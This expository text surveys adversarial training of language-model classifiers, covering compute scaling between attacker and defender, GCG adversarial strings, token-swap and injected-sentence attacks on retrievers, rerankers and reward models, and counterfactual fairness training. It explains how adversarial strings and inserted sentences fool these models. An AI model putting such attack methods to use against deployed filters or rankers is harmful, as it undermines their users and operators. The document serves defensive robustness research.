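In the first round the model sees 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones. From the fourth round on, it sees 800 attacked texts and 200 clean ones. Once the pool holds more than 800 texts, sampling favours recent texts and those with a high loss. GCG increases from 8 search steps per text to 64 over the course of training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops finding inputs that fool the model.

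This is a compromise between plain augmentation and attacking the model at every update. The model trains on both new and old attacks in every round.

### Size alone does not reliably help

Before adversarial training, the effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on the harmlessness task, but not on spam.

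Later work on other kinds of model has found similar results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of models that score chatbot answers. Gradient-guided token swaps succeeded against 86% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68% for the 3-billion and 88% for the 8-billion. For chatbots, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger models take more resources to attack but are not correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

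*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025), which covers models used in search engines, found that robustness followed a smooth curve as model size increased after adversarial training, but no clear curve without it.

### Fewer examples, more compute

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds (only 5,000 training texts). Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, although a low rate can also mean that the attack's search has lost its signal, as happens against overconfident classifiers. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose.

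Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but they used more computation in total. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a round with a model ten times larger takes roughly ten times as much computation. If that model needs half as many rounds, it still uses about five times as much computation overall.

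Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put a number on this by reanalysing the published Pythia data, with the analysis plan registered in advance. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as

$$C_{\text{defence}} \propto N^{0.60}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times the adversarial training compute, or between 2.6 and 6 times at the ends of the interval. Since every Pythia model learned from the same amount of text, pretraining compute grows tenfold over the same step, and the defence takes up a shrinking share of the total budget.

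Howe and colleagues wanted to spend similar amounts of compute on each model, so they trained the smallest Pythia model for 60 rounds and the largest for five. In both cases, the attack's strength rises from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training. By the third round, an attack on the smallest model runs for about 11 steps and an attack on the largest for about 42. Large models thus faced strong attacks much earlier, which may account for part of their apparent sample efficiency. Their early rounds also took more compute as a result, so the compute comparison may be biased against them. Canale lists the changing recipe as a limitation, and also warns that exponents fitted on small models can underestimate the growth at larger sizes.

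### What the attacker gains from more compute

The attacker's side was more regular than the defender's. Let $\rho$ be the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines of the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time and $a$ is 1. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the success rate to 9%, and a hundred times the compute raises it to 50%. If $a$ is 0.5, a hundred times the compute raises it only to 9%. Larger models often had a smaller $a$ (with compute measured as a share of the model's pretraining compute), but there were exceptions, such as the token-by-token attack on spam, where larger Pythia models had a larger $a$.

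Adversarial training lowered attack success rates but did not stop this climb. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. The training used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, so the attacker was using a tenth of the defender's adversarial training compute on a single email. However, the defender only has to train once, while an attacker who needs a new string for every email has to repeat the computation each time.

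A robustness score measured at one fixed attack budget can go out of date as soon as compute gets cheaper. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* describes a search model trained to resist misspellings and shuffled words. A modest attack search fooled it 9% of the time, but one with more candidates and four times as many steps fooled it 78% of the time.

### Offence against defence

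To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needs, per text, to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size gives one line. A line with slope $s$ means

$$C_{\text{attack}} = c\,(C_{\text{defence}})^{s}$$

To keep the attack success rate at 2%, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does if the slope $s$ is 1, but can increase it by less if $s$ is below 1. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 and the attacker needs 10 units of compute when the defender uses 100. If the defender uses 400, the attacker needs only 20. If both sides instead double their original compute, the attacker has 20 units and needs only about 14, so the success rate rises above 2%.

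All the slopes for Pythia on spam were below 1, meaning that for a given model, attackers gained ground when both sides increased their compute at the same rate. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

More hopefully, Howe and colleagues argue that attacks could come to require more compute than defence if the trend across model sizes continues, though none of their models had reached that point. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so the same amount of defence compute forces the attacker to use more. A defender can therefore move to a larger model instead of training the same one for longer. Suppose each tenfold increase in size multiplies the defender's compute by 10 and the attacker's by 30. Starting from 100 units for defence and 10 for attack, three such increases lead to 100,000 and 270,000.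 The attack then takes more compute than the defence, even though the line for each individual model still has a slope below 1.

Canale's exponent gives the idea some support. When a model is ten times larger, an attack with a fixed number of steps takes about ten times as much compute, while the defender needs only about four times as much to keep the attack's success rate below 10%. This assumes the test attack ran for the same number of steps at every model size. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models, which are far outside the range of the data.

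Other evidence is less encouraging. Large and small models improved at similar rates during adversarial training, so large models kept any initial lead but did not extend it. Much of the increase in the compute an attacker needs also comes from running a bigger model. An attacker who could find working strings on a small model and reuse them on a large one would avoid that increase. A 2% threshold may also be too lenient for a spam filter, since someone who sends 50 different emails at that success rate gets one through on average.

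### Cheaper training on newer models

GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a method needing less could make the slopes more favourable to the defender. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They repeated the pool method on three of the same tasks, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as well as Qwen2.5 and Pythia models. They compared it with training on perturbed embeddings, the less compute-intensive alternative described earlier, and with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors in the network's inner layers.

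These are GCG's success rates on IMDB. The last column divides the compute per training step for the pool method by that for latent training:

| Model | No defence | Pool of attacked texts | Perturbed embeddings | Perturbed inner layers | Cost of pool relative to inner layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 22 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 5 times |
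| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 6 times |

Latent training took less compute and was more robust in all three cases, but it lowered clean accuracy by one to five percentage points. The pool method did much worse than in the original study, where every model ended below 5%. He and colleagues note that more rounds might improve it. The pool method also did worst on the largest model, the opposite of what better sample efficiency would suggest, but the three models come from different families, so the effect of size can't be separated from their other differences.

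Their own method uses less compute still, on average 30% less per step than latent training. It freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the inner vectors at the last 20 positions of the text. To speed up the attack, it searches on a copy of the model without the least important quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers. After this training, GCG succeeded 15%, 26% and 33% of the time on the three models. On Qwen2.5, random strings succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for GCG's gradient-guided strings. GCG therefore probably missed weaknesses, and its 26% success rate likely understates how easy that classifier is to fool.

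These follow-ups don't settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage at larger scale. Canale reanalysed the original data, and He and colleagues' largest model is a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. Their main results also keep the attacks fixed, so they don't show how latent training changes the slope.

### Does the robustness carry over?

A deployed classifier will meet attacks it never trained on. Howe and colleagues tested several kinds of change:

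| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Robustness carries over at every size |
| GCG | The weaker token-by-token attack | Robustness carries over at every size |
| Random strings | GCG | Small models gain somewhat, large ones less |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string inserted 90% of the way through | Large models keep most of their robustness, small ones often less |
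| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the front | No size is reliably robust |

The third row is the only one in which small models did better. Training on random strings cut GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can still learn something simple from this training, such as to discount odd text at the end, which large models have already learned.

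The last two rows matter most in practice, because a spammer can put a string anywhere. Moving the string slightly forward undid much of the benefit of training for some small models. The larger models stayed robust, which is the best evidence in the study that size helps with unfamiliar attacks. But putting the string at the front still worked against models of every size. This may be because every attacked text in training had its string at the end, so the models learned to discount the end of a text rather than irrelevant strings in general. Because the front-placed attack is much slower, Howe and colleagues ran it with only one random seed, so its exact success rates are uncertain.

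### Swapped tokens and injected sentences

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested a wider range of changes to the text, from editing existing words to inserting whole sentences. It covers three kinds of model that output a score instead of a label. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker puts the best candidates in order, and a reward model rates chatbot answers, usually to train a chatbot. The main tests used models with 110 million to 3 billion parameters.

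In the token-swap attack, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a bad answer until it outscores a good one. The search takes up to 512 steps. In the injection attack, the attacker adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, to a good text and succeeds if the score goes up.

Training adds a penalty whenever an edited text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

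$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If an inserted advertisement raises a passage's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$, but there is no penalty if it lowers the score. Training on swaps and training on injections use the same formula and differ only in their edits.

The table gives attack success rates at medium training strength, with the average number of search steps in brackets for swaps. The last column combines training on swaps, injections, simple typing errors and perturbed embeddings:

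| Model | Attack | No defence | Trained on swaps | Trained on injections | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Swaps | 100% (16) | 100% (18) | 100% (16) | 100% (24) |
| Retriever | Injection | 31.2% | 30.2% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Reranker | Swaps | 98% (62) | 88% (178) | 100% (52) | 95% (151) |
| Reranker | Injection | 21.1% | 21.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reward model | Swaps | 95% (94) | 68% (258) | 92% (142) | 65% (272) |
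| Reward model | Injection | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The reranker is the clearest example of training against one attack failing to protect against another. Training it on swaps nearly tripled the number of steps an attacker needed, but injected sentences worked as often as before. Training it on injections almost eliminated that weakness but made swaps slightly easier. Some defences increased vulnerability to other attacks. After the reranker was trained on typing errors, 23% to 29% of injected sentences succeeded against it, depending on the strength of the training. Only the reward model became noticeably more resistant to swaps after training on injections.

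Combined training came close to the best result in every row except the reranker's swaps, where training on swaps alone did better. On ordinary inputs, average task performance rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. But combined training includes only known kinds of edit, so it isn't guaranteed to protect against others. Token swaps also still succeeded against most texts when the search ran long enough.

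The researchers also tested the reward models by using them to train a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B. A chatbot that learns from a reward model's ratings will drift towards any answers the model overrates, so the training tends to expose the model's weaknesses. They trained the chatbot once with an ordinary reward model and once with one that had undergone combined adversarial training. A separate language model then compared the two chatbots' answers and preferred the second's more often, by about four to seven percentage points. The gain is small, but the chatbot could exploit any flaw it found in the reward model, including ones outside the list of edits used in adversarial training.

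## Counterfactual logit pairing in toxicity classification

The training methods described so far try to keep a classifier's label fixed when an attacker edits a text. Similar methods can promote fairness by keeping the label fixed when the text mentions a different group of people. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Words like "gay" appear relatively often in comments that raters labelled toxic, so a network can learn to treat the word as evidence of toxicity.

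### Measuring the effect of an identity term

A counterfactual pair is a text and a copy in which one identity term replaces another. Garg and colleagues say that a classifier has counterfactual token fairness if the two scores are always close:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability that $x$ is toxic, and $\Phi(x)$ contains every copy of $x$ made by swapping terms on a fixed list. This perturbation set is tiny. With 35 terms on the list, a comment that mentions one of them has only 34 copies.

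The counterfactual token fairness gap is the average difference in score over these copies:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$$

The same classifier scored "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28 and "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46. If the list contained only these four terms, the gap for "Some people are gay" would be 0.73, the average of the score differences 0.96, 0.70 and 0.52. The gap for a dataset is the average gap over all texts that contain a listed term.

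Because the gap is an average over term swaps, it can be small even when one swap changes the score greatly. If "Some people are straight" scored 0.98 with "gay" and 0.02 with every other term on a 35-term list, its gap would be only 0.03. The gap also depends on the classifier's confidence. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 100 would turn scores of 0.98 and 0.02 into 0.51 and 0.49, which would nearly eliminate the gap, but a threshold of 0.5 would still label only one of the sentences toxic.

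### Three ways to reduce the gap

The simplest method, blindness, replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder. The placeholder shows that a comment mentions some group but not which one, so the gap for listed terms is zero. Other words can still reveal the group, as in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged. It works like augmentation with random synonyms and has a similar weakness, because a network can label both texts in a pair correctly while scoring one at 0.6 and the other at 0.99.

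Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) penalises that difference directly. If $g(x)$ is the logit, $J$ the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ the pairing weight, training minimises

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)}\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, which differ by 7.8. The pair therefore adds 0.39 to the loss at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 39 at $\lambda = 5$. The ordinary loss for wrongly scoring "Some people are gay" at 0.98 is 3.9, so the penalty is ten times as large as the ordinary loss at the higher weight.

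The penalty in counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) comes from adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018 as a defence for image classifiers. Their method pairs an image with an adversarially perturbed copy, whereas CLP pairs a comment with a copy that has a randomly chosen identity term swapped in. CLP therefore trains against typical swaps instead of the worst one. Finding the worst of 34 copies would take only 34 forward passes, but Garg and colleagues sampled one copy per comment to save computation.

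### Listed and unlisted terms

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 others. They measured the gaps on comments from a different forum, using only comments of at most ten tokens because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. The figures are averages over ten training runs:

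| Training | Gap, non-toxic comments | Gap, non-toxic, held-out terms | Gap, toxic comments | Difference between groups in true negative rate | Difference between groups in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
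| CLP, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| CLP, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The strongest pairing cut the gap on non-toxic comments from 0.140 to 0.002 for the training terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for the held-out terms. The held-out improvement is uncertain because the gap doesn't fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

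The embeddings explain much of this. After training with $\lambda = 5$, the average cosine similarity between identity terms was 0.87, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training. The network had learned to treat the 35 words as nearly the same word, but the penalty does not bring the embeddings of unlisted words closer to theirs.

A model with a small gap can also still give wrong scores. Blindness gave the sentences about gay, straight, Jewish and Muslim people the same score, 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 it labelled all four toxic. The ordinary network had made that mistake only with "gay". "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 under blindness because "Christian" was a held-out term, so blindness created a new disparity between religions. CLP did much better, scoring all five sentences 0.13 or 0.14.

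### Pairs that should not match

Some counterfactual pairs, which Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals, deserve different labels. For example, "That's so gay" uses "gay" as an insult, but "That's so straight" isn't an insult. These pairs raise the same problem as one-character edits that reverse a sentence's meaning.

Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among non-toxic comments, since a toxic comment may attack a stereotype that applies to only one group. They therefore tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. With $\lambda = 1$, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network uses the same embedding for a word in every comment, so making terms interchangeable in harmless comments also makes them interchangeable in insults. The restriction still leaves some asymmetric pairs, since swapping the identity term can turn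 a harmless mention of "black power" into "white power".

### Does the training harm performance?

Garg and colleagues write in their abstract that the methods do not harm classifier performance. They base this on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

That figure covers the whole Wikipedia test set, including the many comments that mention no identity. Among comments containing a training term, Garg and colleagues found that the methods that reduced the gap correctly classified more non-toxic comments but fewer toxic ones at a threshold of 0.5.

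They examined these errors for CLP with $\lambda = 5$. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the ordinary network caught 83 that CLP missed, and CLP caught 20 that the ordinary network missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, compared with none of the 20. A network that ignores which group a comment mentions will tend to miss comments that are toxic only because of that group.

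However, this doesn't explain the other 56 comments, two-thirds of the losses. CLP may have lowered the scores of comments with identity terms in general, so that mildly hostile ones fell below 0.5. A lower threshold might then recover some of them, but with more false alarms. Garg and colleagues didn't test this.

The losses were also uneven. With $\lambda = 5$, the average difference between two groups in the share of toxic comments detected rose from 8.2 to 11.2 percentage points, while the difference for non-toxic comments fell from 8.4 to 4.1. Equalised odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups, therefore worsened for toxic comments and improved for non-toxic ones. The weakest pairing, $\lambda = 0.05$, slightly reduced both differences and still halved the gap on non-toxic comments, so it looks like the best compromise in the experiment.

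The claim of no harm holds for the classifier's overall ranking of comments, but counterfactual logit pairing makes the classifier worse at catching abuse that mentions the groups concerned. Garg and colleagues report this trade-off in the body of the paper.

### Choosing better pairs

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) used the language model GPT-2 to try to keep asymmetric pairs out of training. The method keeps a swapped sentence only if GPT-2 assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. If a sentence about terrorism mentions Muslims, for example, GPT-2 will probably assign a lower probability to the version with another group, because it has learned the stereotype. The filter then drops the pair, so the classifier is not trained to treat the two sentences alike.

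BERT was trained on posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The F1 score combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. On Gab, F1 was 73.3 with ordinary training, 70.0 with CLP on non-hateful posts only, and 73.3 with filtered CLP. On Stormfront, the scores were 78.5, 77.6 and 82.0. Filtering therefore removed the drop in F1 relative to ordinary training.

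It is less clear whether the filter works for the intended reason. When human annotators chose between two swaps, they agreed with GPT-2 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested the Gab classifiers on stereotyped sentences, where a swap can change the correct label. Filtered CLP cut the average difference in logits from 2.22 to 0.75, almost the same as the 0.76 for CLP on non-hateful posts. The researchers count this reduction as an improvement, but the filter was supposed to let the classifier treat these pairs differently.

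A list of terms also misses most of the ways people refer to a group. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses a language model to rewrite whole comments instead. In one example, the instruction "make this not about Muslims" produced a comment about yarmulkes, which swapping identity terms would not do.

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, used generated pairs for training. They combined a longer list of terms with rewrites by GPT-3 and by a network trained to change which group a sentence mentions. They asked crowdworkers whether a moderator should treat the two comments in a pair alike. For swaps between men and women, Christians and Muslims, or black and white people, most workers said yes for 94% to 98% of pairs. In a random sample of all pairs, the figure was 79%. Workers often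 said no when an identity term replaced a word like "boys", since "You Hindus don't go fishing" can sound mocking where "You boys don't go fishing" doesn't.

Dorner and colleagues trained RoBERTa with CLP and measured how often it gave the same label to both texts in pairs that people had approved. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates:

| Pairs used for CLP | Balanced accuracy | Approved pairs with matching labels |
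|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Swaps of the 50 terms from the 2018 paper | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| All swaps and generated pairs | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| The same, filtered by a model of human judgements | 85.9% | 97.4% |

Training on pairs generated by the rewriting network made the classifier's labels more consistent but lowered balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, a drop that could easily go unnoticed in an overall AUC. This training also generalized better to other kinds of pair. A classifier trained on the 50-term swaps gave matching labels to 86% of the network's pairs, while one trained on the network's pairs gave matching labels to 95% of the 50-term swaps.

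Filtering made no clear difference. The model of human judgements recognised only 29% of the pairs that people thought should not match, so most of those pairs stayed in the training data. The human judgements were also noisy. When Dorner and colleagues collected two more opinions on 500 doubtful pairs that one worker had approved, the majority disagreed with that worker on 47% of them.

More recent results still differ between non-toxic and toxic text. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that training on counterfactual copies made Dutch classifiers more consistent on non-toxic template sentences. On toxic ones, they matched the original classifier for age terms but did worse for the other six categories, including religion and nationality. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) extends the idea to models that generate text.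 It argues that the usual reward models and reinforcement learning don't make a model behave the same way on prompts that differ only in demographic details, and proposes training objectives that do.

### Identity swaps as a test of moderation systems

Identity swaps are also useful for auditing systems whose inner workings are secret. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with about 35,000 counterfactual pairs. They compared terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding majority. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score most in every service and both datasets, while terms for Latinx people often lowered it. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased.

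Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI, finding its service the least fair of four and Google's the fairest. Their main measure, demographic parity, compares how often a service flags real comments about different groups. Those comments can differ in how toxic they are, whereas a swap holds the rest of the sentence fixed. Google's good result was also close to that of random labels. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Google's service flagged 58% of the non-toxic comments in one dataset, and a service that flags comments indiscriminately will treat groups equally.

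The same problem affects the counterfactual gap, which is zero for a classifier that flags everything. This is a practical concern for language models used as moderators. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Reports of the gap therefore need to include both false positive and false negative rates. Hu also found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident, so gaps in their scores are hard to compare without calibration.

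Garg and colleagues concentrated on non-toxic comments, whereas *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examines missed abuse. It takes hateful templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate-speech detectors, and changes only the group under attack. Changing the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the templates for the language model Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. In some cases, a model missed an attack on one group but recognised the identical sentence as hateful when it targeted any other group in the test. These models are far more consistent than the 2018 network's scores would suggest, although the two measures differ.

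Language models can change their answers after harmless rewording, so a reversal after an identity swap is not necessarily about identity. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and separately paraphrased the same questions. Both edits changed the model's answer at nearly the same rate, about 15%. The same may not hold for hate speech, but an audit that swaps identity terms needs paraphrases as a baseline before it attributes the whole difference to bias.

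Slurs that a community has reclaimed are a harder case, because the correct label can depend on who is speaking. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Annotators from the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between the systems and the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use.

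Chance and Chang then added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. As with CLP, fewer false alarms came with a greater risk of missing abuse. Training a classifier to ignore identity can't solve this problem, because the right answer depends partly on the speaker's identity, which a short post often doesn't reveal.

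## Robust training scored on fairness metrics

Counterfactual logit pairing trains a classifier on swapped identity terms. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested whether training on ordinary synonyms makes a classifier fairer as a side effect. Their synonym lists had no explicit identity swaps, so "girl" could become "girls" or "women" but not "boy". They expected a network that ignores small changes in wording to rely less on words that name a group.

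The experiments used a convolutional network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) and BERT trained with SAFER, the smoothing method based on random synonyms. The datasets were Jigsaw, about 1.8 million online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and Bias in Bios, online biographies from which a classifier predicts each person's occupation.

### Equality differences

Their fairness metrics compare error rates between groups and involve no word swaps. For toxicity, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that it flags by mistake. The true positive equality difference (TPED) adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate:

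$$\text{TPED} = \sum_{z \in Z} \left|\text{TPR}_z - \text{TPR}_{\text{overall}}\right|$$

Here $Z$ is the set of groups. The false positive equality difference (FPED) is the same sum for false positive rates.

Suppose a classifier catches 60% of all toxic comments, 70% of those that mention men and 50% of those that mention women. The TPED is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If two groups make up the whole dataset, the overall rate lies between their rates, so the TPED equals the gap between them. Each additional group adds a term to the sum. The Jigsaw totals cover at least seven categories of gender and sexual orientation, so they aren't comparable with the Bias in Bios totals, which cover only men and women.

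For Jigsaw, Pruksachatkun and colleagues add the two differences to get a score called EOdds, which is zero when equalised odds holds exactly. For Bias in Bios, they use only the TPED because they want to know whether the classifier recognises men's and women's occupations equally well.

### Results on toxic comments

The comparison includes three fairness methods. Instance weighting changes how much each training text counts, to weaken the link between identity terms and labels. HardDebias removes the direction that separates male from female words in the embedding space. The third method is adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to recover group membership and the classifier learns to prevent it. This method appears in the paper's tables as "adversarial training", but it doesn't perturb any inputs.

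| Network and training, Jigsaw | AUC | EOdds | FPED | TPED | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 27.0% |
| IBP | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 93.4% |
| IBP with gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.237 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 91.2% |
| Instance weighting | 0.955 | 0.505 | 0.196 | 0.309 | 21.4% |
| HardDebias | 0.951 | 0.525 | 0.221 | 0.304 | 40.4% |
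| Adversarial debiasing | 0.955 | 0.491 | 0.198 | 0.293 | 64.4% |
| IBP and instance weighting | 0.889 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 94.2% |
| IBP and HardDebias | 0.923 | 0.459 | 0.169 | 0.290 | 89.0% |
| IBP and adversarial debiasing | 0.920 | 0.473 | 0.192 | 0.281 | 90.1% |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.553 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 95.0% |
| SAFER | 0.918 | 0.286 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 96.7% |
| SAFER with gender pairs | 0.968 | 0.347 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 91.7% |

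IBP cut EOdds from 0.508 to 0.184, while none of the fairness methods on its own changed EOdds by more than 0.02. IBP also raised certified accuracy from 27.0% to 93.4% but lowered AUC from 0.957 to 0.913. SAFER roughly halved BERT's EOdds and slightly raised its AUC.

More robustness can't be the whole explanation, at least for BERT, because ordinary BERT already had a certified accuracy of 95.0% and SAFER added less than two points. Combining methods gave mixed results. Instance weighting lowered IBP's EOdds a little further, but HardDebias and adversarial debiasing raised it to 0.459 and 0.473, which undid most of the improvement.

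### Results on biographies

| Network and training, Bias in Bios | Accuracy | TPED | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 78.7% | 0.131 | 11.5% |
| IBP | 74.3% | 0.127 | 70.2% |
| IBP with gender pairs | 74.9% | 0.104 | 71.1% |
| Instance weighting | 75.5% | 0.118 | 9.5% |
| HardDebias | 76.7% | 0.106 | 7.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 77.3% | 0.114 | 18.0% |
| IBP and HardDebias | 73.5% | 0.101 | 71.5% |
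| BERT, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.148 | 16.4% |
| SAFER | 74.4% | 0.134 | 72.6% |
| SAFER with gender pairs | 76.1% | 0.097 | 73.3% |

Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that IBP improves fairness more than the bias mitigation methods on both datasets, but their figures for Bias in Bios contradict this. Plain IBP has a TPED of 0.127 there, worse than all three bias mitigation methods (0.106 to 0.118), which also keep more accuracy. The paper's conclusion extends the claim to BERT, but the tables include no bias mitigation method for BERT to compare with SAFER.

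The improvement from 0.131 to 0.127 may also be chance, since the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Adding pairs such as "he" and "she" to the lists of allowed swaps had a much larger effect, lowering the TPED to 0.104 with IBP and 0.097 with SAFER. This makes sense because these pairs train the network not to let a person's gender affect the predicted occupation.

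On Jigsaw, the same pairs of gender terms made EOdds worse, raising it from 0.184 to 0.237 with IBP and from 0.286 to 0.347 with SAFER. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the pairs cover only male and female terms, so they can't help with sexual orientation or non-binary gender. That would explain a small benefit, but not why EOdds got worse.

### A classifier that rarely predicts "toxic"

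Another explanation is that plain IBP made the network flag very few comments. Equality differences don't measure accuracy, and Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out that a classifier that catches no toxic comments from any group has a TPED of zero. They don't report the underlying true and false positive rates, so the balance of the dataset matters.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) used a sample that kept the natural class balance of the Jigsaw data, with 583 toxic comments out of 7,400 (7.9%). A classifier that always answers "non-toxic" is therefore right 92.1% of the time. Because no edit can change its answer, its certified accuracy is also 92.1%, close to the 93.4% for IBP. Its EOdds is zero, the best possible score.

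The AUC of 0.913 rules out a network that gives every comment the same score, which would have an AUC of 0.5. But AUC only measures how well a network ranks comments, so it can be high even if nearly all of them score below the threshold. Certified accuracy gives a weak lower limit on how many toxic comments the IBP network catches. If 79 of 1,000 comments are toxic and the network classifies at least 934 correctly, it misses at most 66 toxic comments and catches at least 13, or 16%. The true figure could be much higher, but the published results don't rule out that the network misses most toxic comments.

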